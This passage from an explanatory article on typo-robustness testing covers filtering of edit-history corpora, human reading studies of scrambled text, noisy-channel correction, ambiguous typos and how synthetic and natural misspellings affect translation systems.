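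Filtering removes many of the bad pairs, but every filter also removes some real errors. The procedure below mostly follows Wisniewski and colleagues, with a check on direction that Max and Wisniewski suggest and a final check by hand.

1. **Keep only edits by people that replace one word with one word.** This removes most rewordings, but also "alot" for "a lot".
2. **Drop pairs with digits, punctuation, number words or more than one capital letter.** Most edits to numbers correct a fact, and most words with several capitals are acronyms. The cost is that "fourty" goes too.
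3. **Require the corrected word to be in a spelling dictionary.** This catches vandalism and bad corrections, but it removes most names and foreign words.
4. **Separate non-word errors from pairs of valid words.** The non-word errors are fairly safe. The other group mixes real-word errors with rewordings, but throwing it away would have cost Wisniewski and colleagues half their corpus, including pairs that French writers often confuse, such as "ses" and "ces".
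5. **Limit the edit distance.** Wisniewski and colleagues allow up to five edits for non-word errors and three for real-word errors. WikiTypo's limit of one is stricter, yet "hörten" still gets through.
6. **Compare the two directions.** If editors change A to B much more often than B to A, then A is probably the error. Rare misspellings may not occur often enough to pass.
7. **Read a random sample in context.** Count how many of the remaining pairs change the meaning, and publish that share with the test.

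Even the first six steps together fail to remove some corrections of valid spellings. A French spelling reform in 1990 made "évènement" acceptable alongside the older "événement", but Wikipedia's editors almost always change the new form to the old one. The pair passes as a real-word error because both words are in the dictionary, they differ by one edit, and the direction of the correction is clear. At least 3% of the corrections replace a valid reformed spelling with the older one.

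Hagiwara and Mita instead trained a classifier on three features of each edit: how much more predictable the corrected line is to a language model, the edit distance relative to the length of the line, and whether only numbers changed. In English, the classifier found 96.9% of the true typo corrections, and 87.4% of the edits it labelled as typos were typos. It labelled 255,056 English edits as typos. If its precision is the same across the corpus, about 32,000 of these change the meaning. A stricter threshold would lower that number but discard more real typos.

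In the GitHub corpus, "typo" also covers errors in grammar, punctuation and capitalization. Only 39% of the errors in the labelled English sample were spelling errors, so a tester who wants character-level noise has to filter the corpus again.

### Text that was already noisy

Some test sets use text that was already noisy when its author posted it, rather than injecting errors. MTNT, which Paul Michel and Graham Neubig released in 2018, pairs Reddit posts with professional translations. Its errors appear where people made them and as often as people made them. But MTNT has no corrected version of the posts, so a tester can't tell whether a bad translation is due to a misspelling, slang or an unfamiliar topic.

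Misspelling is probably a small part of what makes MTNT hard. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in one part of it are misspelled, a much lower rate than most synthetic tests use. Karpukhin and colleagues point instead to new words and names, terms from other languages, unusual grammar and emoticons. They also mention "catho", a deliberate French shortening of "catholique" that is five edits from the full word. Training on synthetic typos helped their system with injected misspellings but made little difference on MTNT.

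MultiLexNorm pairs social media text in 13 languages, mostly from Twitter, with hand-cleaned versions. Its English part has 1,967 sentences, with 6.9% of the words marked as noisy. The noisy words include abbreviations such as "u", which the cleaned version expands to "you", as well as misspellings. Testers can compare a system's output on the original and cleaned versions of the same message, but MultiLexNorm has no reference translations for scoring translation output.

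| Test set | Clean version | Reference translation | Errors in their original context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated talks with injected errors | Yes | Yes | No |
| MTNT | No | Yes | Yes |
| MultiLexNorm | Yes | No | Yes |

In 2024, Peters and Martins knew of no corpus with all three. Adding professional translations of MultiLexNorm's cleaned sentences would create one, at least for the languages where it has enough text.

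## How well people read misspelled and scrambled text

A typo test assumes that people can still read the text, whether the misspellings come from a program or an edit history. Many people believe this because of a paragraph that spread across the internet in September 2003. According to the paragraph, "a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" had found that letter order doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters of each word stay in place. The unknown author had scrambled the paragraph by the same rule, and most people could read it. Belinkov and Bisk's German passage came from the same meme.

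In reading experiments, people usually understand text with swapped letters but read it more slowly than normal text. Replacing letters with wrong ones slows them far more than swapping letters does.

### The Cambridge study that never took place

Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, heard of the paragraph when a journalist asked a colleague for its source. He knew of no such study in Cambridge. The idea goes back to Rawlinson's 1976 PhD thesis at Nottingham University, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*.

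Rawlinson ran about 36 experiments, counting all the variants. Some texts kept only the first and last letter of each word in place, and milder ones kept the first two and the last two. Others replaced the moved letters with x's, to show how much misplaced letters still help readers. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify the middle letters largely independently of their position. In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, he wrote that randomising the middle letters had little or no effect on how well skilled readers understood a text. The meme turned this claim about understanding into a claim that letter order doesn't matter. Reviewers rejected the papers he wrote on the main findings, and the thesis was never published.

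Davis scrambled three BBC News sentences under the meme's rule to show how much readability depends on the text. "A vheclie epxledod at a plocie cehckipont" is fairly easy to read. "A tageene ceacnr pintaet who deid aetfr a hatospil durg blendur" (a teenage cancer patient who died after a hospital drug blunder) is much harder. In the easier sentence, the letters stayed within their own half of the word.

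Several features made the original scrambled paragraph easier to read. In one of its sentences, eight of the 15 words are unchanged. Most of these are short function words such as "the" and "and", which preserve the grammar and help the reader guess what comes next. Many letters move only one place, and "porbelm" is easier to read than "pborlem". "Toatl" also keeps more of the sound of "total" than "ttaol" would. None of the scrambled words in the sentence spells another word, although Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, point out that pairs such as "form" and "from" become identical if a reader ignores the order of the inner letters. Finally, the content is predictable. A program that shuffles inner letters at random also leaves short words unchanged, but it doesn't ensure any of the other features.

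### What a swap costs

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much swapped letters slow reading. Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the altered sentences, the researchers swapped letters in every content word (nouns, verbs and the like) longer than four letters, which came to about 40% of all words. The last column of the table converts the students' reading speeds into time.

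| Letters swapped | Examples | Words per minute | Extra time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | could, solve, problem, asked | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | cuold, slove, probelm, aksed | 227 | 12% |
| At the end | coudl, sloev, problme, askde | 189 | 35% |
| At the beginning | oculd, oslve, rpoblem, saked | 163 | 56% |

The students answered comprehension questions after 30% of the sentences, with high accuracy, yet half the students said they had not understood a few words. A reader can miss a word and still follow the sentence, but a translator needs every word, and an arithmetic problem may depend on the missed word. Rayner and colleagues also think that their figures understate the effect of scrambling, since they left the short words and function words intact.

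A study in French found a similar slowdown from inner swaps. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019), in *Reading without spaces*, gave students seven-word sentences and swapped two neighbouring inner consonants in three of the words. Silent reading took 2,107 milliseconds per sentence instead of 1,875, again 12% longer.

A second group read the same sentences aloud, which shows whether people recover the intended word. They pronounced 98.8% of the target words correctly in the clean version and 94.3% in the swapped version. In most of the errors, people read the misspelling as written, and some of them may have known which word it stood for. Each sentence also disappeared after four seconds, so a slow reader could lose points for running out of time.

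The outer letters may matter more because they are easier to see. Neighbours crowd an inner letter on both sides, while an outer letter has a space on one side. Rebecca Johnson and Morgan Eisler tested this by filling the spaces between words with # signs. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the last letter then lost its advantage over the inner letters, but the first letter kept it. The first letter's advantage therefore seems to come partly from its role in recognising the word, perhaps because it narrows down the possible words.

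The distance between swapped letters also affects how much a swap disrupts reading. Pagan, Blythe and Liversedge compared three swaps near the start of a word. Exchanging the first and third letters disrupted reading more than exchanging the first and second, and exchanging the second and third disrupted it least.

MulTypo, Zhao and colleagues' generator, never selects the first letter for a typo, so it largely avoids the position where errors disrupt reading the most. But it favours the end of the word, which is the next most disruptive position. Belinkov and Bisk's swaps leave the first and last letters in place, so they are the mildest kind.

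### Why wrong letters cost more than misplaced ones

Text with swapped letters is easier to read than text with replaced letters. Rayner and colleagues contrast their results with *Reading mutilated text*, a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser that replaced letters. The table gives reading time as a multiple of the time for normal text.

| Replacement letters | Inside the word | At the end | At the beginning |
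|---|---|---|---|
| Similar in shape | 2 (pncblem) | 2 (problnc) | 2.5 (qroblem) |
| Different in shape | 3 (prkylem) | 3 (problky) | 4 (fyoblem) |

Comprehension suffered in every condition except the one that replaced inner letters with similar ones. Even there, reading took twice as long, whereas the worst swaps in the 2006 experiment added 56% to reading time. The two experiments were three decades apart and may have altered different shares of the words, so the exact ratio between the slowdowns means little, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the share of words alone.

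Swapping letters disrupts reading less than replacing them because all the original letters are still there. In one group of theories, readers register the relative order of letters instead of assigning each letter to a fixed position. Warrington and colleagues describe one such model, SERIOL, which represents "dog" by the pairs DO, OG and DG. "Problem" has 21 such pairs. Swapping two neighbouring letters reverses one pair and leaves 20 intact, but replacing two letters removes every pair containing either of them, leaving 10. Randomly shuffling the five inner letters leaves an average of 16 pairs intact.

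Counting ordered letter pairs doesn't explain the effect of position, because "rpoblem" and "porblem" keep the same number of pairs from "problem", yet "rpoblem" is harder to read. The SERIOL model explains the difference by weighting the pairs differently, with less weight for letters crowded by their neighbours.

A swap may also disrupt reading more if it crosses the boundary between two morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word. Rayner and colleagues give the example of "susnhine", which is harder to read than "sunhsine". If readers recognise "sunshine" partly through "sun" and "shine", "susnhine" damages both parts, while "sunhsine" leaves "sun" intact.

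Evidence is mixed on whether swapping letters across a morpheme boundary makes a word harder to recognize. The claim that it does rests on a 2005 study that used only 12 items, according to Kahraman, Kırkıcı and Beyersmann (2025) in *Two decades later*. Most research uses priming, in which a string of letters flashes up just before a word to test whether it speeds up recognition of that word. Kahraman and colleagues list 14 such studies, including their own. Strings with letters swapped across the boundary still helped recognition in ten of them, did not help in three, and helped only some readers in one. Many of the ten also have design problems, such as comparison strings that looked too unlike the word. A test designer can reasonably ignore morpheme boundaries, or record them and check afterwards whether they made a difference.

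### Differences between readers

Nearly all of these figures come from university students reading their first language. Older readers seem to understand text with swapped letters as well as younger readers do. Warrington and colleagues compared 20 young adults with 20 people aged 65 to 76, and both groups answered about 94% of the comprehension questions correctly, with or without swaps. Swaps at the beginning of words slowed the older group more, but only when they went back to reread. This difference disappeared in a second experiment, where the researchers corrected each word once the reader's eyes had moved past it.

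Afterwards, the participants went through the sentences on paper and circled any word they did not understand. Of the 40 participants, 31 circled none of the swapped words, and nobody circled more than two. This looks much better than the result from Durham, where half the readers reported such words, but these participants had already read the sentences once, which may have helped them.

In the French experiment, swaps slowed readers with larger vocabularies and better spelling more than the others, because the more skilled readers had been faster on clean text and lost much of that lead. Among children, however, Pagan and colleagues found that the disruption lasted longer in weaker readers.

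Findings conflict for people reading a second language. Kahraman and colleagues tested 107 native speakers of Chinese on English words, and strings with swapped letters helped them no more than strings with replaced letters. Native English speakers did benefit when the swap fell inside the stem. But two eye-tracking studies the paper cites found that Chinese speakers read English sentences faster with swapped letters than with replaced ones. The extra clues in a sentence may explain the difference.

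The effect of swapped letters also depends on the language. Many Hebrew words contain the same consonants in a different order, so readers have to register the order precisely. Kahraman and colleagues cite experiments from 2009 in which swapped letters did not help Hebrew readers, and slowed them when the swap produced another real root. A swap rate that is harmless in English may therefore be too high for Hebrew.

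Evidence on dyslexia is indirect. Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues (2022), in *Parafoveal processing and transposed‐letter effects in dyslexic reading*, showed students strings such as "enarly" at the edge of vision, then replaced them with the correct word, "nearly", as soon as the students' eyes reached it. The 25 dyslexic students were less flexible about the position of the first letters than the 26 students without dyslexia, so the misplaced letters helped them less. The same team tested children in *Parafoveal Processing and Transposed‐Letter Effects in Developmental Dyslexic Reading* (2024). The 18 dyslexic children gained more from swapped letters than from replaced ones, although they were less sensitive to swaps than other children. Nobody in either study looked directly at a misspelled word, so the results can't show how well dyslexic people read a page of typos.

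### What counts as readable

"Readable" can mean that people read the text quickly, that they understand it accurately, or that they can work it out given enough time. People read text with inner swaps a little more slowly than normal text, but they mostly understand it accurately. They may understand the scrambled sentence about the hospital only if they have enough time to work it out. For a typo test, people need to understand the text accurately but not quickly, because the system isn't being timed against them. But a tester who writes that "humans read this text easily" needs reading times to support the claim, because it is about effort.

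The readability of noisy text depends on at least the type of error, its position in the word, the length of the words and the share of words altered. The published experiments cover few combinations of these. Zhao and colleagues' middle setting, 40 typos per hundred words, is close to the share of altered words in the Durham experiment, but fewer than a third of the typos that MulTypo makes are swaps. Its replacements probably make text much harder to read than swaps do, and none of the sentence-reading experiments above tested deletions or insertions.

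Counting the edits in a text is not enough to tell how legible it is. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) replaced letters with look-alikes from other scripts, as in "εrgo" for "ergo". They showed crowd workers two altered versions of a word, without the original, and asked which was more legible, also allowing "both" or "neither" as answers. A formula based on the number of replaced letters and their distance from the originals agreed with the researchers' judgements of legibility only 56.7% of the time. The study tested look-alikes rather than typos, and the workers saw single words without context, but the simplest measures of damage did poorly even on this narrow task.

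### A small reading check

A tester can measure how well people read the misspelled or scrambled text in a particular test by giving them some of its items. Twenty readers and 40 items are enough for a first estimate.

1. **Prepare two versions of each item**, one clean and one with exactly the noise that the system will receive.
2. **Split the readers into two groups.** The first group gets items 1 to 20 clean and 21 to 40 noisy, and the second group gets the reverse. Nobody sees the same item twice, and every item has a clean control group.
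3. **Ask for the answer, and record the time.** Set no time limit, or slow reading will turn into wrong answers.
4. **For a few noisy items, ask readers to type out the original sentence.** This reveals words that they skipped without needing them for the answer.
5. **Add items that nobody can read.** Warrington and colleagues mixed ten random strings such as "eoynam" into their circling task, and participants circled nine of them on average. Someone who claims to understand such strings isn't doing the task. Online, this matters a great deal: Seth and colleagues kept 150 annotators and excluded 686 who failed the first quality check.

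If readers answer 93% of the clean items correctly and 88% of the noisy ones, the noise accounts for a loss of five percentage points. Without the control group, the tester might blame the typos for the whole 12% error rate, including the 7% that occurs on clean text. With 400 answers per version, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, and somewhat more in practice because each reader answers many items. A check of this size can show that a system's 30-point loss is far larger than people's, but it can't show that the noise has no effect on people.

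The tester should report who the readers were and whether they were reading their first language, and give separate results for each typo rate. It also helps to read the items that the clean group answered correctly and most of the noisy group missed. In some of them the typo will only have made a word hard to recognise, but in others it will have removed information needed for the answer.

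## When a typo changes or destroys the answer

A formula from spelling correction helps to tell whether a typo has only made a word hard to recognise or has destroyed information.

A reader who meets a misspelling works back from the letters on the page to the word the writer meant. A good candidate fits the sentence and could easily have turned into those letters. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, write this as

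P(*w* | *x*) ∝ P(*w*) × P(*x* | *w*),

where *x* is the word as typed and *w* is a word the writer may have meant. P(*w*) is the probability of *w* at that point in the sentence, and P(*x* | *w*) is the probability that someone who means *w* will type *x*. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, multiply the two factors for each candidate, then divide each product by the sum of all the products.

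One of their examples is "acress". Without context, it is slightly more likely to mean "across" than "actress", because "across" is much more common. But it appeared in the phrase "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". When the formula includes just the words immediately before and after the typo, "actress" becomes about 2,000 times as likely as "across".

People may read in a similar way. Norris and Kinoshita (2012), in *Reading through a noisy channel*, treat the early stages of vision as noisy, leaving the reader unsure which letters are present and in what order. Their model, built on this principle, accurately simulated how people decide whether a string of letters is a word in English, French and Dutch.

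### "Form" and "from"

Suppose a reader sees the word "form". The writer may have meant "form" and typed it correctly, or meant "from" and swapped two letters. The numbers in the table are all invented, and assume a typist who types "form" correctly 98% of the time and turns "from" into "form" 0.1% of the time.

| Text | Word meant | Probability in context | Probability of typing "form" | Product | Result |
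|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train form Leeds was late" | from | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 95% |
| | form | 0.00001 | 0.98 | 0.0000098 | 5% |
| Calendar entry: "Form 12" | from | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.000006 | 0.2% |
| | form | 0.004 | 0.98 | 0.00392 | 99.8% |

In the first text, "form" makes so little sense that the reader assumes it is a typo. In the calendar entry, "form" could refer to a numbered document, or it could be a typo for "from" and give the start of an appointment. "From" fits slightly better, but the reader still takes "form" at face value because people type words correctly far more often than they make any particular mistake. If the writer meant "from", the reader will misread the entry without noticing.

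If a program instead scrambles the inner letters of every word, "form" and "from" each come out as "form" half the time. The second factor is then the same for both words, so only context can distinguish them. Context is still enough to identify the word in the sentence about the train, but in the calendar entry it favours "from" by 60% to 40%, so the reader knows that the word is uncertain.

The result also depends on how often the writer makes mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin work through the example "two of thew", where "thew" is a rare word for muscular strength. If people mistype one word in 20, "the" is about 35 times as likely as "thew" to be the intended word. If they mistyped fewer than about one word in 670, and each kind of typo became rarer in proportion, "thew" would be the better guess.

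### How common real-word errors are

Typing "form" for "from" is a real-word error, so a spellchecker that only looks for unknown words will miss it. Jurafsky and Martin repeat the range from Kukich's survey, which puts real-word errors at 25% to 40% of all spelling errors. Flor and Futagi (2013) report a lower share for the ETS Spelling Corpus, a collection of annotated essays in which single real words made up 12.85% of misspellings and single non-words 80.05%.

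Programs that make random edits produce real words too. *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (Hemmer, Brachat and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1986 study by James Peterson in which 13% of typos matched another word in a list of 100,000 words, and 15% did with a list of 350,000. Gao and colleagues were therefore wrong to assume that a typo would almost never produce a word.

A tester can't find real-word errors just by looking for suspicious words. Hemmer and colleagues repeat an example from a reply to Peterson, in which "coping" appeared 26 times in a body of text, 22 times correctly and four times as a misspelling of "copying". Without context, the best guess is that "coping" is spelled correctly, which is true 85% of the time.

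### Words that collide when scrambled

Sperduti and Moreo measured how often scrambling makes different words identical. They sorted the letters of each word alphabetically, so every scramble of a word gives the same string. Sorting the inner letters turns both "form" and "from" into "form". Sorting all the letters also merges pairs such as "listen" and "silent".

They applied both methods to the British National Corpus, a collection of roughly 100 million words of English. They then used BERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, to test whether context could tell the colliding words apart. They hid each occurrence of a colliding word and checked whether BERT scored it higher than the words it collided with.

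| | Inner letters sorted | All letters sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Colliding words, out of 1,094,782 distinct words | 1,372 (0.13%) | 13,904 (1.27%) |
| Average occurrences of each colliding word | 1,828 | 2,567 |
| Occurrences in total | about 2.5 million | about 36 million |
| Share of running text | about 2.5% | about 36% |
| BERT chose the right word | 96.58% | 97.01% |

Collisions are rare in running text only if the first and last letters stay in place. If all the letters move, more than a third of the words a reader meets could be read as another word. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that collisions are relatively rare in English, which is true of the list of distinct words, but running text repeats common words. The totals in the table account for this by multiplying the number of colliding words by their average frequency. They nearly match the 2,551,690 and 36,231,306 sentences in the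 BERT test.

That third includes many words that nobody would misread. "With" collides with "whit", and "there" collides with "three" and with the names "Reeth" and "Ehret". BERT's accuracy is a better measure of the damage. It would get about one word in 1,200 of running text wrong with inner letters sorted, and about one in a hundred with all letters sorted.

Even these figures are probably too low for real scrambled text, because BERT saw the rest of each sentence unscrambled, while a reader of scrambled text has to work out the neighbouring words as well. Sperduti and Moreo acknowledge that they were testing whether colliding words appear in different contexts, not whether BERT can read scrambled text. Newer models may read scrambled text better, since *Word Form Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 accurately reconstructed heavily scrambled words.

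Common words also raise the average, because someone who always chose "with" over "whit" would almost always be right without reading the sentence. BERT did better than that on some words, recognising "cloud" 99.9% of the time although "could" is far more common. But it scored below the 50% expected from guessing on "enquire" (47.5%, against "Enrique"), "spectre" (39.1%, against "sceptre") and "premiss" (31.3%, against "impress"). Some of these failures may come from the scoring method, which averaged the scores of the pieces when BERT's tokenizer split a word.

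### Learning from sorted text

Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia: one on the normal text, one on text with inner letters sorted, and one on text with all letters sorted. They then tested each model on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, using text in the same form as its training data.

| Training text | Training steps | Average GLUE score | Judging whether sentences are grammatical |
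|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 500,000 | 0.712 | 0.195 |
| Inner letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.675 | 0.106 |
| Inner letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.709 | 0.138 |
| All letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| All letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.694 | 0.083 |

With four times the training, the model with sorted inner letters nearly caught up with the clean model, while the one with fully sorted words did not improve. Sperduti and Moreo infer that sorting the inner letters mostly hides information, which more training can recover, and that sorting all the letters destroys some of it.

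The scores support the first half of this claim better than the second. At 500,000 steps, the model trained on fully sorted words scored higher than the one trained on sorted inner letters, which is odd if its text held less information. It fell behind only with longer training. The training text for both models also kept words of fewer than four letters in their normal form, so "who" and "how" stayed distinct, and the experiment left out much of the ambiguity in the corpus count. The clean model did not get the longer training, and might have pulled ahead again with it.

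*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives stronger evidence that scrambled text keeps most of the information these tasks need. Its method groups words that the noise could make identical and replaces each word with a stand-in for its group. The model can't tell the words in a group apart, but typos can no longer make it mistake one for another. On six GLUE tasks, ordinary BERT averaged 86.2% accuracy on clean text and 15.7% when a search chose harmful scrambles of words' inner letters. With the stand-ins, BERT averaged 81.4% even under the worst possible scrambles. Lost information can therefore explain no more than about five of the 70 points that ordinary BERT lost.

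When the noise was instead one edit inside each word, including insertions, deletions and substitutions, the best version of the method scored 71.3% in the worst case. Lost information might therefore explain a drop of up to 15 points. The true figure may be lower, because the method processes each word separately, without using context.

### Where context cannot help

Context repairs a typo when it makes one candidate much more likely than the others. In the constructed examples below, it doesn't.

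| What the typo hits | Meant | Typed | Why context fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Book a table for 6 | Book a table for 5 | Both are ordinary requests |
| Name | Forward this to Marta | Forward this to Maria | Either person may exist |
| Code | Order part KX40 | Order part KZ40 | Codes have no meaning that could rule one out |
| Negation | The clinic is not open on Sundays | The clinic is now open on Sundays | Both sentences make sense |
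| Unit | The sample weighs 20 mg | The sample weighs 20 g | Both weights are possible |
| Very short input | Define "angel" | Define "angle" | There is almost no context |
| Task about spelling | How many letters are in "running"? | How many letters are in "runing"? | The letters are the subject of the question |

In the last example, a reader can recover the intended word but can't tell whether the answer should be seven or six, because the writer may be asking about the misspelling itself. In the other examples, the reader has no reason to suspect a typo.

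A misspelling that isn't a word can be ambiguous too. Jones and colleagues give the example of "aut", which may come from "at" or "aunt". The surrounding words usually show which one the writer meant, but a one-word search query has none.

Numbers are the clearest case, because nearly every string of digits is a valid number. Hemmer and colleagues studied errors made by optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of text into characters. If the software reads "Total" as "otai", only a few dictionary words are close enough to be the original, but if it reads 0.45 as 0.46, then 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 are just as plausible as the correct 0.45.

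To measure the difference, they calculated how often an ideal corrector would choose the wrong word if it knew the exact error probabilities and word frequencies but ignored context. With 7% of characters replaced at random, it would get 4.7% of the words on receipts wrong and 4.2% of those on forms. The rates were lower for legal documents, educational texts and handwritten prose. Trained correctors that used context also did worse on receipts and forms. Under heavier noise modelled on OCR errors, ByT5, the best of them on average, had a word error rate of 29% on receipts, 21% on educational texts and 10% on legal documents.

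For single numbers, though, ordinary prose was about as hard as receipts, or harder. Numbers in prose are often small counts, years or round figures, so changing a digit usually produces another common number. Arithmetic word problems contain many such numbers.

Some codes contain a built-in check. The last digit of an ISBN, the number that identifies a book, depends on all the others, so changing any single digit makes the number invalid. A reader or program can then detect the error, but usually can't tell which digit is wrong.

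### The same edit in different tasks

An edit can be harmless in one task and fatal in another. In the sentence about the clinic, changing "not" to "now" has these effects:

| Task | Answer before | Answer after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the topic | Health care | Health care | Unchanged |
| Count the words | 7 | 7 | Unchanged |
| Can I go there on a Sunday? | No | Yes | Changed |
| Translate into French | A negative sentence | A positive sentence | Changed |

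Jones and colleagues make the same point with numbers. Changing 2 to 6 doesn't affect the answer if the task is to say whether the number is even, but it does if the task is to find the remainder after dividing by three, because 2 leaves a remainder of 2 and 6 leaves none.

A list of dangerous words is therefore only a starting point. A sentiment test can usually tolerate typos in dates and prices, but a test of extracting data from invoices can't. General similarity ratings have the same problem. Michel and colleagues ask people to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning from 0 to 5, where 3 means that the key information is the same but the details differ. A changed price may be a detail in a restaurant review but key information on an invoice.

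### Protecting strings or leaving them exposed

Protecting these strings makes the test fairer, because the system no longer loses points for information it never received. Zhao and colleagues protect number words as well as digits. They accept slightly less realistic typos so that the scores reflect robustness to typos and not changed numbers. Spelling correctors take a similar precaution. According to Jurafsky and Martin, systems such as Google's do not change numbers, punctuation or single letters.

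The effect of protecting words that contain digits depends on the text. These words make up about 1.6% of the educational texts that Hemmer and colleagues studied, so protecting them hardly changes the test. On receipts they make up 24.6%, so a test that protects them doesn't cover errors in about a quarter of the text, including the amounts that matter most.

Users do mistype doses, dates and account numbers, and a test that allows typos in these values shows how a system handles them. But the usual score doesn't suit such a test. If someone types 5 g instead of 5 mg, a system that calculates correctly with 5 g has read the message correctly, even though the result could be dangerous. The useful measurements are how often the final result is wrong and how often the system flags an implausible value or asks the user to confirm it.

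For a robustness score, the better default is to keep typos out of the words and numbers that determine the answer. A tester who cares about the consequences of wrong numbers should run a second test that allows typos there and report it separately, because a single average would combine cases where the system misread the text with cases where the typo removed the information it needed.

### Sorting the items

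Even with protected strings, some typos will change the answer in ways nobody predicted. Human checks can find them. For *Adversarial GLUE*, a set of deliberately difficult test items, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed each item to five people and kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority answer matched the original label.

The paper's figure of around 90% invalid or ambiguous items overstates the problem. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the generated items because they failed to fool other models or changed too much of the text. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because people disagreed, and 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

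On the sentiment task, annotators agreed more about text with typos than about text with most other edits. Before filtering, agreement was 0.50 for typos and between 0.20 and 0.24 for the other methods that altered individual words, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when people had to judge whether a sentence answers a question, agreement on the items with typos was only 0.16. Agreement this low may reflect a hard task as well as damaged text, so some annotators should also judge the clean version.

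The following procedure adapts this method to sort items into three groups.

1. **Flag the risky items.** Let a program mark every item in which an edit touches a digit, name, code, unit or negation, or turns a word into another dictionary word. Also mark very short items and tasks about spelling.
2. **Choose qualified readers.** Wang and colleagues accepted only people who answered at least 85% of 20 practice items correctly.
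3. **Show five readers the noisy item without the original.** Ask for the answer to the task, and let them say that they can't tell. Don't ask whether the text looks similar, because two very similar texts can have different answers.
4. **Show five other readers the clean item.** If they disagree or miss the label, the item was already faulty and doesn't belong in the test.
5. **Sort by the answers to the noisy item.** If at least four readers give the original answer, the item is unchanged. If at least four agree on a different answer, it is changed. Everything else is ambiguous.
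6. **Check a random sample of the items that the program did not flag.** If three out of 200 turn out to be changed or ambiguous, about 1.5% of the unflagged items probably have the same problem.

The table shows how this might work for three items, with invented answers.

| Original | Noisy version | Answers from five readers | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many legs does a spider have? | How mnay legs does a sipder have? | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | Unchanged |
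| What is 48 plus 17? | What is 47 plus 17? | 64, 64, 64, 64, 64 | Changed |
| What is the French for "aunt"? | What is the French for "aut"? | tante, tante, can't tell, can't tell, can't tell | Ambiguous |

Typos that form real words will mostly end up in the changed group when the context doesn't reveal the error. Readers of "Form 12" won't report that they are unsure, because they have no reason to doubt the word.

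The robustness score should use only items whose answers are unchanged by the typo, and the clean score should be calculated on the same items. Items whose answers change can go back into an ordinary test if the tester corrects the label, for example by changing the answer to the sum with 47 to 64. Ambiguous items have no single right answer, but they can show whether a system asks what the user meant or guesses.

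The tester should also report the size of each group. Suppose that in 4% of a published test's items, the typo changed the correct answer but the label wasn't updated. A system that reads every item as people do will lose about four points. A three-point drop on that test is therefore not evidence of fragility.

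## Why synthetic and natural noise give different results

Systems often score differently on typos generated by a program and on misspellings made by people, even when the test items are the same. The two kinds of noise usually also differ in how many words they change, how often they turn one word into another, and how likely the misspellings are to appear in the system's training data. Most published comparisons vary several of these at once, so a difference in scores does not by itself show that one kind of error is harder than the other.

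### The first comparison

Belinkov and Bisk added synthetic and natural noise to French, German and Czech TED talks, then had three systems translate them into English. char2char reads and writes single characters, and Nematus works with words and pieces of words. charCNN keeps words whole but builds a representation of each one from its letters, using filters that span six characters. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN on clean talks and used existing German and Czech models for the other two. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores.

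| System | Clean | Inner swap | Fully scrambled | Keyboard error | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
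| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

All the scores fell steeply, and natural errors did the least harm in every row. But they also changed fewer words, so this doesn't show that natural errors are milder. The keyboard noise put a wrong letter in every word, while the lookup tables of collected misspellings had entries for only 41% of the French words, 40% of the German and 51% of the Czech, and the rest stayed intact. BLEU rewards runs of up to four matching words. If errors hit 41% of words at random, about 12% of four-word stretches contain no error (0.59^4), whereas the keyboard noise leaves no error-free stretches.

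Dividing the loss by the share of misspelled words doesn't make the comparison fair, because it overstates the harm of natural errors. The French system lost 25 points with natural errors in 41% of the words and 34 points with keyboard errors in all of them, which makes a natural error look almost twice as harmful as a keyboard error. But the system started with 42.54 points, so it couldn't keep losing them at the same rate as more words were misspelled.

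Swaps come closer to a matched comparison with natural noise because they skip words of fewer than four letters. But this means they change only longer words, while the lookup tables of collected misspellings mostly replace short, common ones. A fair test would have applied a swap, a keyboard error and a collected misspelling to the same words.

### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

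Belinkov and Bisk also trained charCNN on misspelled text to see whether this would make it more robust to misspellings. For each kind of noise, they replaced the clean training data with one noisy copy. For the mixtures, they drew one kind of noise at random for each sentence. The table gives some of the French results.

| Trained on | Clean test | Fully scrambled | Keyboard error | Natural errors |
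|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Scrambling | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
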